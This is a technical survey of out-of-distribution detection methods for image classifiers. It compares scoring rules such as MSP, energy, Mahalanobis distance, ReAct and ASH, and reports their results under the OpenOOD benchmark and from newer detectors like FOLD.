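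Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between MSP and the energy score with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number. The MSPs were 1.00 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. The wider gap in energy doesn't improve the AUROC, since both scores rank this pair correctly.

The averages are better evidence. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and six OOD test sets, energy reduced the mean FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the mean AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On textures, FPR@95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. For CIFAR-100, the mean FPR@95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6% and the mean AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. Energy uses logits that the classifier has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a temperature other than 1.

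GEN, or generalized entropy, goes back to the softmax probabilities but uses more of them than the MSP does. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{GEN}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} p_{(k)}^{\gamma}\left(1 - p_{(k)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(M)}$ are the $M$ largest probabilities and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A high value marks an unfamiliar image. A small $\gamma$ makes the score sensitive to minor probabilities. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with probability 0.94 contributes 0.75 to the sum and a class with probability 0.001 still contributes 0.50. The cutoff at $M$ classes keeps hundreds of negligible probabilities from swamping the sum. Since GEN uses only probabilities, it treats (4, 1, 0) and (8, 5, 4) as identical, just as the MSP does.

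### Distances between features

All the scores so far depend on the logits, so they can miss an unfamiliar image that lies far from the training data but well inside the region the classifier assigns to one class. Distance-based scores are designed to detect such images. *No True State-of-the-Art?* shows what each approach can miss, using two synthetic datasets of points in a plane. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the decision boundary and the training points, and the MSP has an AUROC of 0% while a simple distance score has 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and near a few stray training points, and the MSP reaches 100% while the distance score reaches only 32.5%.

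#### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a multivariate Gaussian, a cloud of points around the class average. All the clouds have the same shape. The score is

$$M(x) = -\min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

where $h$ is the image's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features spread around their class averages. The formula measures distance relative to the usual spread. If features vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, a deviation of 5 there adds only 0.25 to the squared distance. In a direction with a standard deviation of 1, the same deviation adds 25.

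The full method has two more components. It changes the image slightly, as ODIN does, but so as to raise $M(x)$. It also computes a distance at several layers of the network and adds the results with different weights, because earlier layers hold details of the image that later ones lose. In the main experiments, a small classifier learned the weights from examples of both ID and OOD images. Lee and colleagues measured what each component contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN:

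| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| With the change to the image | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| With both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The distance alone beat the MSP but not ODIN, and it accounted for less than half of the full method's AUROC gain over the MSP.

House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, and the Mahalanobis distance lost its advantage on some harder tests. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for the MSP. They traced the problem to directions in which ID and OOD features look alike. Only about 120 directions separated the two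 groups, and the many others added to the distance and obscured the difference.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term:

$$\text{RMD}_c(x) = \text{MD}_c(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)$$

Here $\text{MD}_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$, and $\text{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class. In directions that don't distinguish the classes, the two terms are nearly equal, so they largely cancel. The score is the smallest $\text{RMD}_c$ over all classes and has no settings to tune.

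The relative Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 81.0%, less than one point above the MSP. With the two datasets swapped, the relative distance reached 89.7% and the MSP 89.3%. On bacterial DNA sequences, the figures were 69.0% and 66.5%. The relative distance thus improved on the original Mahalanobis distance more than on the MSP. Results were mixed for large networks pretrained on other data. The BiT network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, reached 94.9% with the relative distance and 85.7% with the MSP. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, the relative distance and the MSP were less than one point apart, and the original Mahalanobis distance did best.

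These scores still have the problem that their performance varies between networks. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, connect this to variation in the length of the feature vectors, which violates the Gaussian assumption. Scaling each image's features to length one before computing the distance improved results across 44 models.

#### Nearest neighbors

The Gaussian assumption can be dropped altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features in their networks failed a statistical test for it. Their score is simply the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image, with a minus sign so that high values mean familiar:

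$$S(x) = -\lVert h^* - h^*_{(k)} \rVert$$

The star means the features are scaled to length one. Scaling is essential because ID images tend to have larger features, which puts them farther apart. Leaving it out raised FPR@95 by 61 points in one experiment. The best $k$ grows with the size of the dataset, and Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the mean FPR@95 over five test sets was 29.2%, compared with 57.7% for the MSP, and the AUROC was 94.6% compared with 90.9%. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the FPR@95 was 54.7% compared with 67.0%. But this second gain came almost entirely from one test set:

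| Test set for ImageNet-1K | MSP, FPR@95 | Nearest neighbors, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| SUN (scenes) | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| Places (scenes) | 74.0% | 78.2% |
| Textures | 68.0% | 10.9% |

Without textures, nearest neighbors would have done slightly worse than the MSP on average. Sun and colleagues got a much better FPR@95 of 38.5%, but they changed the classifier as well as the score. They used a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

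The method stores features from the training set and searches them for each new image. On ImageNet this took 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for the MSP and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis distance. Storing features from only a random 1% of the training images cut the time to 7.0 milliseconds with about the same accuracy.

#### Virtual-logit matching

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, argue that logits and features each lack something. The last layer ignores some changes in the features, so an image can have very odd features and still produce ordinary logits. A general measure of odd features, on the other hand, ignores which class the image resembles. They therefore combine the two, in three steps:

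1. From the training images, find the $D$ directions in which the features vary most. For a new image, measure the length $r$ of the part of its features that lies outside these directions, called the residual.
2. Multiply $r$ by a constant $\alpha$ to make a "virtual logit" for an extra, unknown class. The constant makes the average virtual logit on training images equal to their average maximum logit.
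3. Apply the softmax to all the logits, including the virtual one. The probability of the extra class is the score, and a high value marks an unfamiliar image:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K} + e^{\alpha r}}$$

For the logits (4, 1, 0), a virtual logit of 2 gives the unknown class a probability of 0.11, and a virtual logit of 6 gives it 0.87. The MSP is 0.94 in both cases. ViM ranks images in the same order as $\alpha r + E(x)$, so it amounts to the energy score plus a penalty for unusual features.

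With a BiT network trained on ImageNet-1K, Wang and colleagues reported a mean AUROC of 90.9% over four test sets, compared with 86.6% for the best of the other detectors they tried. The method adds about as much computation as the network's last layer requires. For the main setting, $D$, *In or Out?* follows the original recommendation of 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with at least 768, and half the number of features for smaller ones.

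### Editing the activations

A different approach keeps an existing score but edits the activations, the values that a layer of the network produces, before computing it. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that OOD images often produce extreme values in a few of the features. These can push up a logit and make an unfamiliar image look familiar. ReAct caps every feature at a limit $c$:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

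The limit is usually the 90th percentile of feature values on ID images. In the main ImageNet experiment it was 1.0, so features of 0.5, 0.8 and 6 would become 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The network then computes its logits from the capped features, and the detector computes the energy of those logits. This adds negligible computation. Capping slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a user can still take the predicted label from the uncapped features.

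On the ResNet-50 and four ImageNet test sets used for nearest neighbors above, ReAct with energy had a mean FPR@95 of 31.4%, compared with 67.0% for the MSP. Energy without capping had 58.4%, so capping accounts for 27 points of the 36-point difference. Capping also lowered the MSP's FPR@95 to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10 it had a small effect, lowering energy's FPR@95 from 35.6% to 32.9% and the MSP's from 56.7% to 53.8%.

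The result depends on where the cap is set. A cap at the 99th percentile gave an FPR@95 of 44.6%, while one at the 65th gave 74.6%, which is worse than no cap. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of Gaussian noise as stand-ins for OOD data.

ASH, short for activation shaping, removes small activations. For each image, it sets the lowest values in a late layer, which make up a large share of the total number, to zero. One version leaves the remaining values unchanged, another makes them all equal, and a third multiplies them by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the activations before and after the removal. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the detector typically uses the energy score. The method assumes that most activations carry detail that the classification doesn't need. ReAct caps strong activations because it treats them as the source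 of the trouble, whereas ASH keeps them and may even amplify them.

### Changing the training

Outlier Exposure trains the classifier with one loss term for ID images and one for outliers, the extra images from outside its classes:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the outliers. The ID term is the usual one, which rewards a high probability for the correct class $y$. The outlier term is smallest when all $K$ probabilities are equal, as *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) shows in applying the same idea to individual pixels. With three classes, equal probabilities give 1.10, and the logits (4, 1, 0) give 2.40. Training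 therefore lowers the MSP on outliers directly, in the hope that this carries over to other kinds of unfamiliar images.

Liu and colleagues compared Outlier Exposure with the MSP of an ordinary Wide ResNet. Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, with images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets removed. Outlier Exposure lowered the mean FPR@95 from 51.0% to 8.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 58.1% for CIFAR-100. It required ten more passes through the training data, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.2% to 5.3%.

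Their own variant trains on energy instead of probabilities. It penalizes ID images with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below another. This reduced FPR@95 further, to 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and 47.6% for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, energy alone had reduced it only to 33.0%, so most of the gain came from the extra images and training.

LogitNorm changes the training loss without using outliers. Under the usual loss, a network can keep reducing its loss on an image it already classifies correctly just by making all the logits larger, which raises the MSP without changing the label. This encourages high confidence on every input, including unfamiliar ones. LogitNorm removes the incentive by dividing the logits by their overall length $\lVert z \rVert$ during training:

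$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}$$

Doubling the logits no longer changes the loss, so training can reduce the loss only by changing their proportions. The constant $\tau$ acts as a temperature. After training, the detector normally uses the ordinary MSP, so LogitNorm is as much a way to improve the baseline as an alternative to it.

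### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much they require beyond a trained classifier. The table leaves out the detection threshold, which every method needs.

| Method | What the score uses | Extra data | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Highest probability | None | None |
| ODIN | Logits and a gradient | OOD images for tuning | $T$, $\varepsilon$ |
| Maximum logit | Highest logit | None | None |
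| Energy | All logits | None | None |
| GEN | Highest $M$ probabilities | None | $M$, $\gamma$ |
| Mahalanobis, full version | Features from several layers and a gradient | Training images; OOD images for tuning | $\varepsilon$, layer weights |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Final features | Training images | None |
| Nearest neighbors | Final features | Stored training features | $k$ |
| ViM | Final features and logits | Training images | $D$ |
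| ReAct | Logits from capped features | ID images; noise images for tuning | Percentile for the cap |
| ASH | Logits from pruned activations | None | Share removed, version |
| Outlier Exposure | MSP of a retrained network | Outlier images | $\lambda$, choice of outliers |
| LogitNorm | MSP of a network trained with a new loss | None beyond the training set | $\tau$ |

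## OpenOOD: the same methods under one protocol

Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers on OOD detection from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern, so most of the published numbers can't be compared. Some researchers had even trained or tuned their detectors on the same OOD data they used for testing. OpenOOD runs many detectors on the same classifiers and images to try to remove these differences.

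### The first version and its mistakes

Yang and colleagues released OpenOOD in 2022 with 35 methods and concluded that the field had progressed significantly. The evidence was strongest on ImageNet-1K, where nine of twelve other post-hoc methods beat the MSP on the near-OOD sets. The best, nearest neighbors, had an AUROC of 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for the MSP. But only four of the same twelve beat the MSP on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, and only the maximum logit did on those for CIFAR-100.

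The ImageNet result reversed in version 1.5, which has different near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. On these sets, the MSP scores 76.02% and nearest neighbors 71.10%. Version 1.5 moved two of the original sets to the far-OOD group and dropped two others. One of the dropped sets, ImageNet-O, contains images that its makers selected because they fool the MSP of a ResNet-50, so the MSP had been at a disadvantage in the original comparison.

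The first version also mishandled the methods that train on outliers. Yang and colleagues gave these methods the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, although Tiny ImageNet was also a near-OOD test set for both CIFAR benchmarks. The classifiers were therefore trained on the same classes they were later supposed to flag as OOD. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turns OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

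Outlier Exposure did badly, even though the leak should have helped it. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets was 76.4%, ten points below the MSP, and its CIFAR-100 classifier labeled only 51.4% of images correctly, compared with 77.1% after normal training. This is probably because Tiny ImageNet also contains pictures of CIFAR classes, so the training lowered the network's confidence on images it should have classified correctly. Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary. In version 1.5, which used cleaner outliers, Outlier Exposure reached 94.82% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, the highest figure in the table.

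Every number in the first version also came from a single run, and Yang and colleagues lacked the computing power to include training methods on ImageNet-1K.

### The rules of version 1.5

Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It covers about 40 methods and four standard benchmarks, whose ID sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 of ImageNet's classes that takes less computation. The main rules are as follows:

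- **Classifiers.** All post-hoc detectors use the same networks. For the CIFAR sets and ImageNet-200, this is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 passes through the data, and for ImageNet-1K it is a ResNet-50 that anyone can download.
- **Repetition.** Results are averages over three training runs, except on ImageNet-1K, where there is one classifier.
- **Settings.** Detectors with adjustable settings use the values that give the best AUROC on separate validation images. The ID part consists of 1,000 images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet.
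- **Outliers.** The classes in the outlier training data don't overlap with those in the OOD test sets. For CIFAR, the outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes that occur neither in Tiny ImageNet nor in CIFAR. For ImageNet-200, they come from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K.
- **Test images.** Each near-OOD group includes a set from the same source as the ID data, so that style gives little away. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that researchers checked by hand.

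Tuning and testing aren't fully separate. The OOD validation images for CIFAR come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and those for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O. The remaining images in both collections serve as test sets. Tuning a detector's settings therefore uses some information about the style of one test set. The MSP doesn't benefit from this because it has no settings to tune.

Some of the people who ran the benchmark had also developed methods it tested. Hendrycks was an author of the first version, and the team behind version 1.5 included co-authors of the ReAct, nearest neighbors and ViM papers. But the results don't look like favoritism, since nearest neighbors and ViM are among the methods that do worse than the MSP on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets.

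### Recounting the results against the MSP

The table shows the AUROC, in percent, of the MSP and ten other methods, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it. The figures come from the published version by Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.09 / 90.97 | 80.90 / 78.74 | 83.69 / 90.82 | 77.14 / 87.56 |
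| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
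| Nearest neighbors | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 80.77 / 80.39 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

The full version of the table has 19 post-hoc rivals, 18 of them with results on ImageNet-1K. Counting those that score higher than the MSP gives this picture:

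| ID data | Near-OOD: rivals above the MSP | Largest gain, in points | Far-OOD: rivals above the MSP | Largest gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 19 | 2.61 (nearest neighbors) | 6 of 19 | 2.75 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 of 19 | 0.78 (maximum logit) | 11 of 19 | 5.16 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet-200 | 1 of 19 | 0.35 (temperature scaling) | 10 of 19 | 3.77 (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K | 6 of 18 | 2.15 (ASH) | 14 of 18 | 10.51 (ASH) |

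On near-OOD, the other detectors beat the MSP in 15 of 75 comparisons, always by less than three points. On far-OOD, they beat it in 41 of 75, sometimes by a large margin. Most of these detectors date from after 2017 and were reported to improve on the MSP, so the near-OOD results show little progress for several years of work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near-OOD was slower partly because researchers had mainly used far-OOD sets to design and test their methods.

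Some of the original gains disappear in OpenOOD even on the same pair of datasets. In Lee and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Mahalanobis distance on the final features beat the MSP by four points, and ODIN beat it by almost seven. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists OpenOOD's results for each test set, and on this pair the MSP has 91.46%, the Mahalanobis distance 91.18% and ODIN 84.58%. The two tests used different networks, and OpenOOD did not tune ODIN on SVHN. The version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers did even worse, scoring 46.31% on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, which is below chance.

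ReAct's gain on ImageNet held up much better. The ReAct paper had reported a large improvement on far-OOD images, and OpenOOD found an AUROC 8.4 points above the MSP's.

With OOD as the positive class, FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, it averages 51% for the MSP and 19% for ASH across the far-OOD sets. On the near-OOD sets, it is 66% for the MSP and 63% for ASH. Neither detector is usable there at that threshold, since it would reject most of the images the classifier was built to handle.

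### No single winner

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no single winner, and the changes in ranking between datasets support this. ASH has the best post-hoc scores on ImageNet-1K, both near-OOD and far-OOD, but on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets it scores 75.27%, compared with 88.03% for the MSP. Nearest neighbors leads on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets but scores almost five points below the MSP on ImageNet-1K's. GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient as its score, beats the MSP by five points on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets, but its 54.90% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets is little better than guessing.

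Only temperature scaling, which computes the MSP from rescaled logits, beats the plain MSP in all eight columns. Its gains range from 0.06 points, far less than the variation between training runs, to 2.33 points on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets.

No single method wins everywhere, but the differences between methods are more than noise. ASH leads the MSP by ten points on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets, with gains of 8.7 points on wildlife photographs, 14.5 on textures and 8.4 on the varied photographs of OpenImage-O. Nearest neighbors leads the MSP by five points on the same sets, but almost all of that lead comes from textures, where it scores 97.09% against 82.43%. On wildlife it is two points worse than the MSP.

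Someone who runs a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-like photographs and wants to detect images clearly unlike them therefore has good reason to prefer ASH or ReAct to the MSP. This doesn't carry over to other settings. A developer who chose ASH for its ImageNet results and applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier would lose about 12 points on both kinds of OOD data. The MSP is seldom the best detector in the table, but it never does very badly.

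### Training methods, outliers and augmentation

Methods that change the training but use no outliers do well on CIFAR-10, the smallest benchmark, where seven of ten beat the ordinary classifier's MSP on the near-OOD sets. The best are RotPred (92.68%), which also trains the network to recognize how far an image has been rotated, and LogitNorm (92.33%). Both also reach almost 97% on far-OOD. Only two of the ten beat the MSP on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, and neither is RotPred or LogitNorm. On near-OOD sets for the ImageNet benchmarks, none of the nine methods tested on ImageNet-200 beats the MSP, and only two of the seven tested on ImageNet-1K do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more complicated training may need larger models or more time. Most of the methods lower classification accuracy by less than one point, but a few lower it much more. CSI, which trains the network to compare altered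 copies of images, lowers it on CIFAR-100 from 77.25% to 61.60%.

RotPred's one very large gain outside CIFAR-10 is on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, where it scores 88.40%, more than ten points above the MSP. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, it scores almost four points below the MSP. Retraining thus shows the same split between near and far OOD as the post-hoc scores.

Outlier Exposure is the exception. It has the highest near-OOD score on every benchmark where Zhang and colleagues tried it:

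| ID data | MSP, near / far | Outlier Exposure, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 94.82 / 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 88.30 / 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.84 / 89.02 |

These are the only near-OOD gains in the benchmark that come close to ASH's far-OOD gains, but they depend on which outliers the network trains on. The outliers for CIFAR come from ImageNet, and so does Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, so the images are of the same general kind even though the classes don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets, Outlier Exposure is slightly worse than the ordinary MSP. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any outlier methods on ImageNet-1K because they could hardly find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test classes.

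Data augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its images, often improves OOD detection, although it was not designed to. AugMix, for example, blends each image with distorted versions of itself. On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets, it raises the MSP from 76.02% to 77.49% and ASH from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best result of any method on those sets. Zhang and colleagues think that more varied training images may lead a network to rely on features that define a class rather than incidental ones that OOD images might share.

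Augmentation doesn't always widen the gap between ASH and the MSP. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which adds blends of two images to the training data, raises the MSP's near-OOD score to 84.13% but lowers ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%. The best combination of augmentation and detector for near-OOD on that benchmark therefore uses the MSP. StyleAugment, which repaints images in other styles, lowers both detectors' near-OOD scores.

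### Other networks and running cost

The ImageNet-1K rankings also depend on the type of network. Most post-hoc detectors were designed with convolutional networks such as ResNets in mind. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test with two vision transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T, which classify about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50. They saw no clear improvement in OOD detection, although they had expected the more accurate networks to do better. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better.

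Changing the network can matter nearly as much as changing the detector. With OpenOOD's ResNet-50, the MSP has an average AUROC of 81.55% over the five ImageNet-1K test sets, and ASH has 88.71%. *Exploiting Local Flatness* gives the MSP's average over the same test sets for several other convolutional networks, ranging from 79.80% with a DenseNet to 88.05% with a RegNet.

The version of a network's weights also affects OOD detection. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined the pretrained models in torchvision, a standard software library, and found that later versions classify better but detect OOD images significantly worse. OpenOOD's sample code loads the first version of the ResNet-50 weights. Many benchmarks use torchvision models, so two teams could test the same detector on "a ResNet-50" and get quite different results.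 Xiong and colleagues attribute the problem to how the models were trained. They propose a correction that needs no retraining and a new training recipe that does well on OpenOOD version 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two foundation models, which are large networks trained on far more data than ImageNet-1K, the ID training set. CLIP classifies an image by matching it with written class names. DINOv2 learns from images without labels, and a simple classifier is then trained on its features. All the networks in the comparison used the ViT-Base architecture, and the detectors were the MSP and the maximum logit. CLIP was substantially better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 was better than the ordinary classifier on both. These gains didn't require a new score, but the comparison lacks the benchmark's usual control over training data.

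In a small test outside classification, Zhang and colleagues applied three simple scores to a network that estimates people's ages from their faces, using pictures of textures and scenes as the out-of-distribution inputs. The results were poor. The MSP's AUROC was 58% on textures and 40% on scenes, the latter worse than chance. Energy was worse than chance on textures, at 45%, and reached 64% on scenes.

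The MSP has a steady advantage in speed. With a ResNet-50 and batches of 200 images, Zhang and colleagues found that the MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct add little to the network's own running time, while ASH, nearest neighbors and RotPred could take orders of magnitude longer. These timings partly reflect the software, since Sun and colleagues had found nearest neighbors only about 50% slower than the MSP. Zhang and colleagues also note that the training features stored for nearest neighbors may expose private data to attack.

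### The full-spectrum setting

The standard benchmarks have no covariate shift on the ID side. Version 1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" setting, which adds covariate-shifted images of the ID classes that detectors should accept as ID. The OOD images are unchanged. The added images come from ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs), ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected ordinary photographs).

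Adding these images lowers most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by more than ten points. The MSP falls from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD. MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into groups, loses the least on near-OOD, falling from 72.85% to 66.17% and overtaking the MSP.

Some rivals keep their far-OOD advantage over the MSP in this setting. GradNorm scores 83.49% on far-OOD, 11 points more than the MSP, but leads by only two points on near-OOD. SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, scores 61.21% on near-OOD, almost the same as the MSP. Adding AugMix raises SHE's near-OOD score to 69.66%, but the MSP's only to 63.14%. SHE with AugMix has the best near-OOD result in this setting, though it is still well below the plain MSP's score in the standard test.

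These scores should be interpreted with care, because the classifier labels only 54.35% of the enlarged ID set correctly, and a detector is still penalized for rejecting the misclassified examples.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard that went online with version 1.5. It has a separate ranking for each of the four standard benchmarks and the two full-spectrum ones. Researchers can submit new methods and use its software to test a detector in a few lines of code. A common protocol removes differences in data and classifiers, but inventors usually still test their own detectors.

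*Exploiting Local Flatness*, from June 2026, is a recent example. Its detector, FOLD, starts from the observation that a network's loss tends to curve more sharply around OOD images than around familiar ones. Measuring this curvature across a whole network is expensive, so FOLD measures it only in the final features, in two steps:

1. Divide the features $h$ by $\lVert h \rVert^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and compute the logits and probabilities from the result. This reduces the influence of the features' overall size.
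2. Add up the curvature of the log-sum-exp of the logits over all feature directions.

Since the last layer is linear, the sum has a simple form:

$$S(x) = \sum_k p_k \lVert w_k - \bar{w} \rVert^2, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ are the last layer's weights for class $k$, and $\bar{w}$ is their average, weighted by the probabilities. A high score indicates an unfamiliar image. If one class has all the probability, $\bar{w}$ equals that class's weights and the score is zero. If the probability is spread over classes with very different weights, the score is high. Like the MSP, FOLD depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, but it also depends on how much the competing classes' weights differ.

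The FOLD team ran its own detector and copied the older detectors' results from OpenOOD version 1.5. The table gives FOLD's AUROC minus the MSP's, in points, for FOLD alone and for its combinations with ReAct and ASH. The near-OOD figure again comes before the slash.

| ID data | FOLD | FOLD with ReAct | FOLD with ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +2.6 / +2.6 | +2.4 / +2.5 | −0.4 / −0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.4 / +4.8 | +0.1 / +5.4 | −0.5 / +5.3 |
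| ImageNet-200 | +0.7 / +1.6 | −0.2 / +2.9 | −0.5 / +4.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | +2.4 / +5.4 | +2.9 / +8.9 | +1.4 / +10.3 |

Plain FOLD beats the MSP in all eight comparisons. Among the older post-hoc detectors, only temperature scaling also does this, and its margins are mostly narrower. FOLD improves consistency, but the size of the gains has changed less. The largest near-OOD gain is 2.9 points, and the largest far-OOD gain is 10.3 points, slightly smaller than ASH's largest in 2023.

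Much of FOLD's advantage also comes from rescaling the features, which helps the MSP too. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged over all the OOD sets is 89.83% for the MSP, 92.01% for the MSP with rescaled features, and 92.46% for FOLD. On ImageNet-200, the averages are 87.41%, 88.31% and 88.65%, in the same order. Rescaling therefore gives the MSP about 83% of FOLD's gain on CIFAR-10 and 73% on ImageNet-200.

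The amount of rescaling has to suit the data. The team chose $\alpha$ using OOD validation images, as version 1.5 allows. It also built a variant, AutoFOLD, that chooses $\alpha$ from ID images alone, by hiding the logit of the correct class to imitate an input from an unknown class. AutoFOLD matches the original result on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets the AUROC drops from 80.7% to 74.9%, more than five points below the MSP.

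Websites that collect published results suggest similar limits for other new detectors, but they are weaker evidence because they are incomplete and don't show who ran each test. Wizwand's *near ood detection* page lists RankOOD as the best method on ImageNet-200, at 85.3%, two points above the MSP. Its best CIFAR-10 entry is still Outlier Exposure, with the 94.82% from version 1.5. Wizwand's *far ood detection* page ranks ASH first on ImageNet-200 at 93.9%, although FOLD with ASH reaches 94.2%. The highest figures on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets are 96.53% for SCALE and 96.79% for a related method, ISH, both from HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Far Ood* page. These are more than 11 points above the MSP but only about one point above ASH.

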